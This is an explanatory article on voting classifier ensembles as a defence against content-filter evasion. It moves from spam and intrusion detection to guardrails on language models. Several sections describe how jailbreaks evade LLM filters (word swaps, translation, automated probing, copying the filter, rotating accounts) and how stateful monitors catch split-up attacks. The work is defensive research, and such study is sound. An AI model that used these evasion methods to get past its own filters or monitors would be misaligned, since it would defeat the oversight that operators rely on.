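# Voting ensembles of classifiers as a defence against filter evasion

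## Filters, evasion and voting classifiers

A content filter is a program that decides whether a piece of text may go through. Mail providers filter incoming mail, network operators filter traffic, and companies that offer language models filter both what users type and what the models write. Many filters use a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort inputs into classes such as "harmful" and "harmless". A voting ensemble uses many classifiers instead of one and combines their votes. Some designs also keep secret which classifiers vote on a given text, to make it harder for someone to work out how to change a harmful text so that it gets through.

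### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A shop's website might answer customers through a chat assistant. Before the customer sees a reply, an output filter gives it a score, such as a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the reply is to be harmful. If the score reaches a threshold the operator has set, say 0.7, the filter blocks the reply and the customer gets a stock apology. Otherwise the reply appears as written.

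Such a filter can go wrong in two ways. A miss (or false negative) is a harmful text that the filter passes, and a false alarm (or false positive) is a harmless text that it blocks. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, give real counts for a spam filter. They ran naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up the evidence from each word as if words occurred independently, over the messages of a linguistics mailing list and the spam that the list had received:

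| | Filter blocks | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 387 | 94 (misses) | 481 |
| Legitimate mail | 2 (false alarms) | 2,410 | 2,412 |

The filter missed about one spam message in five and stopped fewer than one legitimate message in a thousand. The experimenters had deliberately produced this imbalance by weighting a false alarm ten times as heavily as a miss. When they raised the ratio to a thousand, which in effect raises the threshold for classifying a message as spam, misses rose to 165 and false alarms fell to one. With a given classifier, an operator can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

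The trade-off can be quite different for a filter on a language model, because the system can try again after a block. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a filter at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, for a model that continued short stories. The filter had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The researchers set a threshold strict enough to reject a third of the model's continuations, and found almost no loss in story quality. On ordinary story data, the share of continuations with an injury fell from about 2.4% to about 0.003%. The second figure is based on two failures and is close to the limit of what the researchers could measure.

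### Evasion and probing

Those figures all describe text that nobody had altered to get past the filter. Evasion means changing harmful content so that the filter passes it, and it can quickly ruin a good filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let a simulated spammer who knew the classifier add up to 20 innocent-looking words to each message, the filter missed all 481 spam messages. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, it still missed 408. Evasion also happens outside text. *Adversarial classification*, a later paper with the same main title as theirs, describes fraudsters who find that one huge transaction attracts attention and switch to many small ones.

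Ziegler and colleagues hired contractors to write injurious passages that the story filter would give a low score, and found that a human author could easily beat the first version of the classifier. The contractors eventually supplied 1,492 such passages. A determined person can therefore beat a filter in an afternoon even if it has a tiny miss rate on ordinary data, so miss rate and resistance to evasion need separate tests.

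Attackers often find a change that gets a message past the filter by sending probes, which are submissions made to learn how the filter decides. Someone whose message has been blocked can delete one sentence and resend it, then restore that sentence and delete another, until the message passes and the last deletion identifies the offending sentence. Each "pass" or "block" decision carries at most one bit of information, but twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one possibility among about a million. A filter that also reveals its score gives away more, since the attacker can tell that a change helped even while the message remains blocked.

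Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) argued in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that an attacker could use probes to map the whole space of inputs that a system accepts, even if the system replies with something as terse as "Request denied". The number of probes needed depends heavily on what the attacker knows at the start. An attacker who doesn't know what type of decision boundary (the dividing line between inputs that the system passes and inputs that it blocks) the system uses might need a number of probes proportional to the size of the space, while one who knows the learning algorithm might need only a few.

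Attackers differ in how much access they have to the filter. At one extreme, an attacker with white-box access has the filter's code, its learned parameters and perhaps its training data, and can search for a successful evasion on a private computer without ever sending the real filter a suspicious message. At the other, an attacker with black-box access can only submit text and observe the filter's decision.

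Many cases fall between the two. The contractors at Redwood Research could see a score, and later got a tool that ranked replacement words by how much each would lower it. In an informal comparison, the tools together made them about ten times as productive. A defence must also account for adaptive attackers, who know what kind of defence is in place and adjust to it. Following standard security practice, Barreno and colleagues assumed that the learning algorithm is common knowledge.

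Attackers also differ in their aims. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants to get one piece of harmful content through with as little change as possible, such as a defamatory letter about a neighbour. In an indiscriminate attack, any success will do. A spammer with ten thousand variants of an advertisement does not care which arrive. Barreno and colleagues treat these as the two ends of a continuous spectrum, and most real attackers probably sit somewhere between them. The distinction matters for any defence that moves the decision boundary, because a small shift may well change the verdict on one chosen text but is much less likely to close every gap in the filter at once.

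### Why many imperfect classifiers can beat one

An ensemble is a set of classifiers, called members, whose outputs the system combines into one decision, for instance by majority vote. The pool is the set of all trained members. The voting set is the set of members whose votes decide a given output, and it may be all or part of the pool.

Voting can make an ensemble more accurate than its members. If each member errs on 20% of inputs and their errors are independent, a majority vote of five errs on about 5.8%, since three or more have to be wrong together. A majority vote of 21 errs on about one input in a thousand.

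Real members never reach that figure because their errors are not independent. They learn from similar data and tend to misclassify the same inputs. An input that many members get wrong together is a common failure. The vote gives no protection against common failures, so an attacker who wants to beat it is in effect looking for them. If all 21 members made identical mistakes, the ensemble would err on 20% of inputs, the same as one member, while using 21 times the computation.

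Voting also helps when the classifiers do not have different specialities. The result of training depends partly on which examples happened to be in the training set, and a vote among classifiers trained on different sets removes some of this chance variation. In an example from *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996), a kind of input belongs to class 1 nine times in ten, but a classifier trained on a fresh sample chooses class 1 only six times in ten. One such classifier is right 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). A vote of very many of them chooses class 1 and is right 90% of the time, the best possible accuracy on that input. But where most of the classifiers choose the wrong class, voting makes the result worse.

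People who build ensembles rarely have a separate training set for each classifier, so they create variety from a single set. Bagging, Breiman's method, trains each classifier on a random sample of the examples, drawn with replacement, so some examples appear several times in a sample and others not at all. The random subspace method instead gives each classifier a random subset of the input features. In a spam filter, for example, two classifiers might learn from different parts of the vocabulary.

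In Breiman's experiments on classification trees, which classify an input through a sequence of simple tests, bagging cut error rates by 6% to 77%, depending on the data. He also found that bagging helps unstable methods, where a small change in the data produces a very different classifier, and can slightly harm stable ones. None of his data sets included inputs designed to evade the classifier. Ensembles were originally built to improve accuracy on honest inputs, and the separate claim that they resist evasion came later.

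### From spam filters to language models

Security systems combined many detectors well before anyone had a theory of why this should make evasion harder. *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2009) describes two widely used open-source examples. SpamAssassin, a spam filter, runs hundreds of tests on an e-mail, adds up the scores of those that fire and compares the sum with a threshold. Snort, which watches network traffic for intrusions, treats a packet as an attack if even one test fires. Both designs let an operator add a test when a new trick appears, and people favoured them largely for this convenience and on the basis of experience and intuition.

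Early spam classifiers worked well until spammers learned to add harmless words to their messages and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. Dalvi and colleagues began the theoretical work by modelling this contest as a game between the spammer and the classifier, each with costs and gains. Write *x* for a spam message, *x′* for an altered version of it, *W*(*x*, *x′*) for the cost of the alteration, and Δ*U* for what the spammer gains when the filter passes a message that it would otherwise have blocked. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost *x′* that the filter passes, and sends it if *W*(*x*, *x′*) < Δ*U*. For each message that arrives, the classifier works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into it, and counts their probability towards blocking it. Against a spammer who adds words, the revised classifier missed 93 of 481 spam messages and raised no false alarms,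 which matches the original filter's performance on unaltered spam.

That recovery is impressive, but it assumes that each player knows the other's costs and gains, and that the spammer knows the classifier itself. The researchers conceded that this was unlikely in practice. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption and studied how an attacker without such knowledge could learn enough about a classifier to attack it. They gave efficient methods for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, and demonstrated them on spam data.

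If the attacker needs to know where the boundary is, the defender can try to blur it. Barreno and colleagues suggested in 2006 that some randomness in the boundary's placement would make a targeted attacker work harder. Their argument was about attackers who tamper with the training data to move the boundary past a chosen point, but their summary of defences also lists randomisation against targeted attackers who only probe the filter. It lists only information hiding against indiscriminate probing. They called the whole discussion speculative. They also noted that randomisation raises the filter's ordinary error rate, and left open the question of how much to use.

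Also in 2006, Perdisci, Gu and Lee, in *Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-based Anomaly Detection*, proposed what they believed to be the first ensemble meant to make an anomaly-based intrusion detector harder to evade. Such detectors learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag the rest. Attackers had learned to pad and re-encode their packets until the byte statistics looked normal. The proposed system described each packet in several ways, by counting pairs of bytes at different distances from each other. It trained one classifier on each description and took a majority vote. An attacker would then have to imitate normal traffic under several descriptions at once, which Perdisci, Gu and Lee called "intuitively harder than evading just one model". A follow-up system that Ariu and Giacinto (2009) described in *McPAD* kept a relatively high detection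 rate against advanced versions of this imitation only in some cases.

In 2009, Biggio, Fumera and Roli complained that the existing reasons for expecting ensembles to resist evasion were "only intuitive and qualitative". For their own comparison, they defined hardness of evasion as the smallest number of features that an attacker must change to get past the classifier, averaged over malicious inputs. They had already joined the two lines of work in 2008, and the hidden voting ensemble dates from about then. In *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, they used the 2004 game to give the first formal support to a randomised boundary. They pointed out that bagging and the random subspace method already supply the randomness, and tried a version of the idea on SpamAssassin.

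Language models have revived the question. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, survey guardrails, which are filters that check a user's prompt before the model receives it, inspect the model's internal state while it works, or check its answer before the user can read it. Guardrails are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get harmful output from a model that has been trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks replace suspicious words, a trick spammers already knew in 2004. Newer ones include translating a request into a language where the model's safety training is weak. In automated attacks, a second language model does the probing by rewriting the prompt based on each response.

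A result about spam may not hold for a model's output filter. A spammer writes the text that the filter checks, whereas someone attacking an output filter controls only the prompt and has to get the model to write something both harmful and acceptable to the filter. Evasion may be harder in this setting because the attacker has less control over the text, but it may also be easier, because a capable model can disguise text in ways that a spammer with a word list could not.

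The case for a hidden voting filter rests on three claims. The first is that voting by itself makes evasion harder, because a text has to fool many members at once, though this depends on how often the members fail together. The second is that hiding which members vote adds enough protection to outweigh the extra errors that randomness brings. The third is that the operator must keep renewing the pool. Dalvi and colleagues saw a hint of this when they ran their game for many rounds. Words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and they then began to count as signs of legitimate mail again. In the word-adding version of the game, the two sides never reached an equilibrium.

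## Working out what an attacker can learn by probing

Before training any members, the designer of a filter needs to write down what an attacker will see, how many probes the attacker can make, and what would count as success. With the shop's chat assistant, a customer sees either a reply or a stock apology, so each probe returns one of two answers. An attacker would learn far more if the page also displayed the filter's score or each member's vote. Someone typing by hand might make a few hundred probes, while someone with a script and no limit on use might make many thousands. Success might mean getting one particular libel past the filter, or getting any embarrassing screenshot at all. These details matter because the theory of probing leads to very different conclusions for different combinations of them.

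### Counting the probes

Lowd and Meek judged how easy a filter is to evade by how many probes an attacker needs. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and has an ideal message in mind, which for a spammer is the best sales pitch. Every change from the ideal makes the message worse for the attacker, and some changes do more harm than others. A pitch suffers more from losing the product's name, for example, than from losing most other words. The attacker probes the filter to find the best message that it passes, or one almost as good. Lowd and Meek counted a class of filters as easy to evade if the number of probes needed grows only polynomially with the number of features, that is, no faster than some fixed power of it.

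Linear classifiers turned out to be easy to evade. When the features are continuous, the attacker can get within any chosen percentage of the lowest cost. When they are yes/no features, such as whether a word is present, and every change costs the same, the attacker can get within twice the lowest cost. Lowd and Meek also proved that, in the yes/no case, working out whether a given feature can ever affect the decision is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works on every such filter. The attacker can still succeed with only partial knowledge of the filter.

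Some filtering rules resist probing. If a filter passes exactly two messages, an attacker who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or by trying every possible message, but no mail service could use such a filter.

Lowd and Meek tested their method on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. One filter used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, both linear methods. The simulated attacker saw only the filters' decisions and, once the attack was under way, could add or disguise only words from a fixed list.

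| Filter | Words available to the attacker | Median probes | Median words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 23 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 25,000 | 34 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random words | 23,000 | 31 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 119,000 | 10 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 10,000 | 12 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random words | 9,000 | 12 |

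With a short word list, the attacker needed about a tenth of the probes, and the message had only a fifth to a half more changes. The medians exclude runs in which the attacker never found a usable starting point (16.3% against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy). But Lowd and Meek designed their algorithm to be easy to analyse and expected that an attacker who knew the domain could use far fewer probes, so an allowance of 9,000 can't be assumed safe.

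*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to a much larger family of classifiers. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and a classifier is convex-inducing if either the inputs it blocks or the inputs it passes form a convex set. Linear classifiers are convex-inducing, and so are anomaly detectors that flag whatever falls outside a sphere around normal traffic.

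The number of probes an attacker needs depends on whether the blocked set or the passed set is convex. Suppose there are *D* features, and the attacker has to halve the remaining uncertainty *L* times to reach the desired precision. If the blocked set is convex, about *L* + √*L* × *D* probes are enough, up to a constant factor, so the number of probes grows roughly in line with the number of features. If the passed set is convex, the best method cited in *Classifier Evasion*, a companion paper by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, needs on the order of *D*⁵ probes. That is polynomial, and so efficient in the theoretical sense, but with a thousand features it comes to about 10¹⁵ probes, which any mail provider would notice.

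Both figures assume that the attacker's cost is a weighted sum of the individual changes. When the cost is instead straight-line distance and the blocked set is convex, Nelson and colleagues proved that no efficient method gets within any fixed percentage of the lowest cost. How an attacker measures cost can therefore matter as much as the shape of the filter.

They also showed that an attacker looking for one low-effort way through can leave most of the boundary unexplored. In contrast, the number of probes needed to copy a general convex boundary grows exponentially with the number of features.

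Whether this result applies to a voting filter depends on the voting rule. Suppose that every member is linear, so each divides the space with a flat surface. If a single objection is enough to block a text, a text passes only if it lies on the right side of every surface. The passed texts therefore form a convex set, and the result applies. Under a majority vote of the same members, usually neither the passed texts nor the blocked texts form a convex set, so the result does not apply. Nelson and colleagues listed among their open problems whether evasion is efficient for any family of classifiers beyond the convex-inducing one.

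Their model also favours the attacker, who knows the features, can submit any combination of feature values, and faces a fixed filter that always gives the same answer to the same input. Nelson and colleagues conceded that real attackers would have to overcome noisy answers and partly unknown features, and would have to write an actual e-mail with the desired feature values. This last step is probably even harder for someone probing a language model's output filter, because they have to get the model to produce the text.

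### Copying a filter from its decisions

*Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) proves a theorem that does apply to majority votes. It shows that an attacker can build a working copy of a filter from a record of its past decisions whenever the defender could efficiently learn the filter in the first place.

Let *H* be the class of rules the defender chooses from, such as all linear classifiers on a given vocabulary, and let *P* be the distribution of inputs the filter ordinarily receives. Let *e* be the lowest error rate on *P* of any rule in *H*. The class is efficiently learnable if some algorithm, given enough labelled examples from *P*, finds with probability at least 1 − δ a rule whose error rate on *P* is at most *e* + ε. The same algorithm must work for every *P* and for all ε and δ between 0 and 1, and the number of examples and computing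 time it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

Theorem 2.1 concerns a defender who deploys the best rule in such a class. An attacker who sees that rule's decisions on enough inputs from *P* can efficiently produce a copy that differs from it on at most a fraction ε of inputs from *P*, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof is short. The defender trained on messages with true labels, which perhaps no rule in *H* fits perfectly, so *e* may be well above zero. The attacker takes a fresh set of messages and labels each one with the filter's own decision, mistakes included. The filter is itself a rule in *H* and fits these labels perfectly, so the lowest possible error rate in the attacker's problem is zero. An algorithm that gets within ε of the lowest possible rate therefore gets within ε of a perfect copy. Such an algorithm exists because the defender chose a learnable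 class.

Vorobeychik and Li tested the idea on e-mail from the Enron corpus, a large public collection of company mail. They trained a spam filter, gave the attacker some of its decisions, and let the attacker train a copy with the same learning method. Copying worked for naive Bayes and considerably better for a support vector machine. The support vector machine was also the more effective learner, so the better training method helped the attacker as well as the defender.

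The guarantee covers only average agreement over ordinary inputs. A copy that agrees with the filter on 999 ordinary messages in 1,000 could still disagree with it on every message that spells drug names with digits, if such messages make up less than a thousandth of ordinary mail. Texts written for evasion tend to be of these rare kinds. An attacker can practise on the copy in private, but the filter may well catch a message that the copy lets through.

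The theorem also assumes that the attacker has as much data as they need and a learning algorithm that gets close to the best rule in its class. Vorobeychik and Li acknowledged that a practical algorithm might settle on a rule that is only locally optimal. Neural network training has no general guarantee against this, so the theorem gives reason to expect that attackers can copy the filters around language models, but does not prove that they can.

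Suppose an operator trains 21 members, keeps their number and nature secret, and has all of them vote on every text. The same text always gets the same answer, so to an attacker the ensemble is a single deterministic classifier. If majority votes of this kind form a learnable class, the theorem applies to the vote as a whole. The attacker can train a substitute of any suitable kind on the filter's decisions, without identifying any of the members. Copying the vote may take more data than copying one member, because the vote is a more complicated rule, but hiding the membership of a fixed voting set does not by itself prevent copying. Vorobeychik and Li found that the copy is generally imperfect if the operator instead draws a new voting set for each text.

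### What a majority vote buys

A fixed vote can still make evasion harder. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a toy model that has *N* yes/no features. The training data consist of one harmless example with every feature set to 1 and one malicious example with every feature set to 0. Every feature separates the two examples equally well, so the designer can choose how many the filter uses.

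For *N* = 11 there are 2,048 possible patterns, and four of the designs compare as follows.

| The filter passes a pattern if | Changes needed from the malicious example | Share of random patterns passed | Chance that a passed pattern is the harmless example |
|---|---|---|---|
| one chosen feature is 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/1,024 |
| most features are 1 | 6 | 1/2 | 1/1,024 |
| all features are 1 | 11 | 1/2,048 | 1 |
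| any feature is 1 | 1 | 2,047/2,048 | 1/2,047 |

A targeted attacker has to change six features to beat the majority vote but only one to beat the single-feature rule. The vote adds no protection against an indiscriminate attacker, because half of all patterns pass under either rule and random guessing therefore succeeds after two tries on average.

Sethi and colleagues derive the figure of one half for an even number of features, but it is exact only when *N* is odd, because an even number allows tied votes. For *N* = 10, 252 of the 1,024 patterns produce a tie, and a filter that blocks ties passes 386 patterns, or about 38%.

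In this model, an attacker trying to evade the single-feature rule has to find out which of the eleven features counts, but can evade the majority vote by changing any six, without knowing how the filter works internally. The vote therefore increases the number of changes needed for evasion while making information about the filter less useful.

The strictest rule in the table looks best only while no attack gets past it. It lets just one pattern through, so a successful attack is identical to the harmless example, and retraining on the same features cannot tell them apart. Because of this worry, Sethi and colleagues proposed keeping some informative features out of an attacker's reach.

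Real filters differ from the toy model in ways that both help and hurt the defender. The model's features are independent, but in real text a single substitution can change many features, so changing six features may take far fewer than six edits. The model also leaves out whether a pattern is still harmful after the changes, and text strung together at random seldom is. The one-half figure is best taken as a warning about what voting doesn't fix, and it doesn't indicate how often real attacks succeed.

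### Withholding scores and rationing probes

The operator can make each probe less informative by returning only the classifier's decision and not its score. Nelson and colleagues point out in *Classifier Evasion* that an attacker who sees a linear classifier's scores can work out all *D* of its weights exactly from *D* + 1 well-chosen probes. An attacker restricted to 1,000 words in the Hotmail experiment could therefore learn the weights of those words from 1,001 scores. With decisions alone, the median attacker used at least 9,000 probes to find one evading message that needed few changes, and still did not have all the weights.

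An attacker can always learn a voting filter's decision by probing. The filter can also leak the number of classifiers that voted to block, which is a score even if the operator doesn't think of it as one. Revealing the separate votes is worse, because it shows which classifiers stopped voting to block after each change. An operator who has to publish a score can round it or add noise, but this also makes it less useful to honest users.

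Rate limits slow an attacker's probing. With a limit of 100 submissions a day, 9,000 probes take three months, and the 261,000 that the median attacker needed with the full dictionary take more than seven years. But Nelson and colleagues observe that attackers respond by opening more accounts or slowing down. With 50 accounts, 9,000 probes take less than two days and 261,000 take about 52 days. The strength of a limit therefore depends on how well the operator controls who can open an account. Limiting only blocked submissions would be easier on ordinary customers, who seldom trigger an accurate filter.

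### Spotting a run of probes

An attacker probing a filter tends to send many slightly different versions of the same submission, and the operator can look for that pattern. Researchers call this stateful detection because the system keeps a record of past submissions instead of judging each one alone.

Most of the detailed evidence is about image classifiers. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, built a two-stage detector that first finds groups of similar images, then checks how the classifier's confidence changes across each group. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so confidence tends to shift during an attack. Successive frames from a security camera are also similar, but they don't show this pattern. The operator can run this check on scores that the public never sees.

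They compared it with Blacklight, an earlier detector that relies on similarity alone, on four kinds of query sequ
ence, with 100 sequences of each kind and 50 queries in each sequence. The counts below are for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

| Kind of sequence | Flagged by Blacklight, default settings | Flagged by Blacklight, tuned | Flagged by the detector of Lee and colleagues |
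|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated images | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One image with random noise added | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Frames from a camera | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Detection by similarity alone either flagged nearly every camera feed or missed more than half of the attacks. In a second test, the researchers hid the attack queries among thousands of ordinary images. Their detector's false-positive rate on ImageNet averaged 6%, against 42% for Blacklight at its default settings. The paper defines that rate in two different ways, however, so the plain counts are easier to trust. Detection took an average of about 20 queries on a collection of small images and 45 on ImageNet. Without a defence, two of the attacks needed between 20,000 and 35,000 queries to succeed, so an operator who acted on the warning would have stopped them very early.

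An attacker can probe the detector itself, so Lee and colleagues kept part of its similarity test random and secret. They tried two attacks that adapt to the detector's responses, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries on any of the 20 images they took from each collection. On ImageNet, the same attacks succeeded against Blacklight 35% and 55% of the time. They conceded that this does not rule out a successful attack, but argued that any attack that evaded the detector would have to distort the image too heavily to be useful.

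These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on text. Attacks on image classifiers change pixel values only slightly, so consecutive queries are near-copies. A language model can reword a prompt until the two versions share hardly any words, so a detector for text has to compare meaning, and do so across accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes the basic defence for language models as keeping a buffer of one user's past queries and responses and blocking the user once there is enough evidence of misuse. This defence depends on each user having a stable account, and the paper acknowledges that attackers may try to evade it by rotating accounts.

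In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) pooled the evidence from all accounts. An ordinary monitor scores how suspicious each request to a language model is, and the system then groups the request with earlier ones of similar meaning, whoever sent them. When a group has collected several moderately suspicious requests, a second language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of requests.

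The main test used hacking tasks that an attacking program had split into innocent-looking pieces and spread over many accounts, which is a different problem from probing a filter. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the ordinary monitor caught 75.0% of campaigns and refused 2.72% of harmless conversations. The pooled system caught 81.1% to 87.2% and refused 2.35% to 3.09%, depending on its settings. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the pooled system caught 65.8% of campaigns while refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations, compared with 55% caught by the ordinary monitor. Even that refusal rate is a burden, because in a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations it means refusing about 400 harmless ones.

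The evidence on probing came from a two-month exercise in which six people with full access to the monitor sent more than 100,000 attacks to try to beat it. Brown and colleagues were surprised that the pooled system also caught ordinary jailbreaks. People refining a jailbreak reused variants of it across sessions, even after switching to a new user identity, and the system flagged them more often as related attempts accumulated. Longer activity within a single conversation improved detection only at first. Brown and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem. Someone who works hard enough at disguising each request can still get part of a task done, and the system's advantage over ordinary monitoring shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

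Monitoring of this kind is aimed at people searching for a way past the filter. Someone who copies the filter, as in Vorobeychik and Li's theorem, can submit ordinary, unrelated messages and record what happens to them. These messages include no series of variants and nothing suspicious to pool. Lee and colleagues, who left substitute models out of their tests, note that building one takes substantial resources and requires training data that closely resemble the target's. A spammer with a large archive of everyday mail may have little trouble supplying such data.

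## Training many members on overlapping subsets

Rate limits and monitoring make probing slower and riskier, but they don't stop a text that fools most of the members at once. How common such texts are depends on how similar the members are, which the operator can control most during training.

### From a policy to a pool

An operator first writes a policy for what the filter should block, and people label examples according to it. Members trained on different subsets still learn from these labels, so an unclear policy produces errors they all share, which resampling can't remove. Some tasks are also hard to label. *Nürnberg NLP at PsyDefDetect* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes a voting ensemble that sorts remarks in emotional-support conversations by psychological defence mechanism. Trained raters reached only moderate agreement on the same task, with a Cohen's kappa of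 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The operator then sets aside test data that no member is trained on. A random split can leak, because a collection of jailbreaks may hold dozens of rewordings of the same prompt. If some go into the training data and others into the test data, a member can score well by recognising a prompt from its training. It is safer to keep each family of near-copies on one side of the split, and to test on examples collected later than the training data. Parikh, Stewart and Treit, who presented Microsoft's malware-detecting ensemble at the Black Hat security conference in 2018, showed how much a leak can inflate a filter's test results. Their ensemble missed 59,131 of about 762,000 malicious samples when some features revealed the labels, and 136,947 after they removed the known leaks.

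Next, the operator draws a subset for each member, trains the members, and checks each one on validation examples separate from the final test. The operator then removes members whose accuracy falls below a set floor. Steigerwald and colleagues kept the best three of five members from each of their first two groups, which cut the running cost by 40%, though they acknowledged that the choice had limited statistical support. A strict floor can also remove members trained on unusual features, and some of those members may catch what the others miss.

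The last step is to record which examples, features, starting model and random seed went into each member. This record matters most when some of the training data turn out to be bad, because the operator can then retire only the members that learned from them. For example, attackers once sent Microsoft synthetic traffic to build up a good reputation for a digital certificate, and the company had to filter that traffic out of its training data. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011), in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, reported preliminary results suggesting that bagging is a promising defence against attackers who plant misleading training examples. Bagging is appealing partly because no single example reaches every member.

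### Bagging and the 63% rule

In standard bagging, each member's sample has as many entries as the full data set has examples, *n*. On any one draw, the chance of missing a particular example is 1 − 1/*n*. The draws are independent, so the chance of missing it every time is (1 − 1/*n*)^*n*, and the chance that the member sees it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*n*.

The expected share of distinct examples in a bootstrap sample of size *n*, drawn from *n* examples, is 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*n*. This is 65.1% for ten examples and 63.2% for a thousand. As *n* grows, (1 − 1/*n*)^*n* approaches 1/e, or about 0.368, so the share approaches about 63.2%. A member bagged from 10,000 examples is therefore trained on about 6,320 different ones, and the rest of its sample is repeats.

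Each member's examples are drawn independently, so the chance that two given members both train on a particular example is 0.632 × 0.632, or about 0.40. Out of 10,000 examples, both members train on about 4,000, only one trains on about 4,650, and neither trains on the remaining 1,350 or so. With 21 members, the chance that none of them trains on a given example is less than one in a billion, so the ensemble as a whole leaves out almost none of the data. The examples that a member didn't train on can serve as its validation set.

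An operator who wants less overlap can draw fewer examples for each member. Another common scheme splits the data into five equal parts and trains each of five members on all but one part. Both percentages in the table are shares of the whole data set.

| Sampling scheme | Distinct examples per member | Examples that two members share |
|---|---|---|
| Four of five equal parts | 80% | 60% |
| *n* draws with replacement | 63% | 40% |
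| 0.5*n* draws with replacement | 39% | 15% |
| 0.3*n* draws with replacement | 26% | 7% |

These figures treat every example as distinct. If the data contain ten rewordings of one jailbreak, a member bagged with *n* draws has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing all ten, so practically every member learns that jailbreak. The operator has to draw whole families of related examples, instead of individual examples, to get members that differ in which attacks they learn.

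### Random subspaces, and what counts as a feature of text

In the random subspace method, each member trains on every example but uses only a random subset of the features. If each member gets half the features, two members share a quarter of all features on average.

If a spam filter's features are words, a member that doesn't use the word "meeting" is unaffected when a spammer adds it. Features can also be short runs of characters, which may survive when someone misspells or breaks up a word. Members can also use different encoders, which are neural networks that turn text into a list of numbers, or each can use the numbers from a different layer of one language model.

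Training each member on a random half of the features probably helps less when the features are an encoder's output than when they are words. Each number in the output can depend on the whole text, so a single rewording may shift all of them. Giving a member a different encoder changes it more than giving it a different random half of the same encoder's output.

In their 2009 chapter, Biggio and colleagues gave two reasons for training classifiers on separate feature sets. Combining a face classifier with a fingerprint classifier can be simpler and more effective than building one classifier for both, and a single classifier with very many features is more likely to overfit, or learn accidents of its training data. Neither reason has much to do with attackers. A year later, the same researchers cited an experiment in which faking one biometric trait was enough to get past a system that checked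 several.

### Spreading the weight

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, tested a more specific reason to expect bagging and random subspaces to help. They credit Kolcz and Teo with the underlying observation that an attacker gains most against a linear classifier by changing the features with the largest weights, so spreading the weights evenly forces the attacker to change more features.

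Suppose a filter blocks any message whose word weights add up to 5 or more, and a spam message has ten suspicious words with a total weight of 10.5. If one word weighs 6 and the other nine weigh 0.5 each, the spammer can get the message through by disguising the heavy word, which lowers the total to 4.5. If all ten weigh 1.05, the spammer has to disguise six of them.

Random subspaces even out the weights because some members never receive the strongest features and have to rely on weaker ones. Averaging the members' weights then shifts weight from the strong features to the weak ones. Bagging may have a similar effect, because each member misses some of the examples that make a feature look informative, but Biggio and colleagues offered this only as an intuition. They found the effect hard to analyse mathematically and ran experiments.

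The experiments used a public collection of e-mails from 2007 and two kinds of linear classifier, logistic regression and support vector machines. The features were 20,000 words in one set of experiments and 549 of SpamAssassin's tests in another. The table gives results for ensembles of 20 members, each trained on half the features or on a bootstrap sample half the size of the data set. Evenness runs from 0, when one feature has all the weight, to 1, when all weights are equal. The percentage in brackets is the average share of unaltered spam caught at false-alarm rates from 0 to 10%.

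| Features and classifier | Single classifier | Random subspaces | Bagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, logistic regression | 0.309 (99.4%) | 0.341 (99.6%) | 0.346 (99.7%) |
| Words, support vector machine | 0.233 (99.3%) | 0.248 (99.3%) | 0.265 (99.7%) |
| SpamAssassin, logistic regression | 0.200 (98.4%) | 0.271 (98.0%) | 0.196 (98.0%) |
| SpamAssassin, support vector machine | 0.147 (98.3%) | 0.365 (97.3%) | 0.154 (98.4%) |

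The researchers then simulated an attacker who knew every weight and changed the most heavily weighted features first. Classifiers with more evenly spread weights were mostly harder to evade. With words as features, bagging always made the classifiers harder to evade. Random subspaces helped logistic regression slightly but never helped the support vector machine, even where they evened out its weights a little. With SpamAssassin's tests as features, random subspaces almost always helped, and bagging made hardly any difference.

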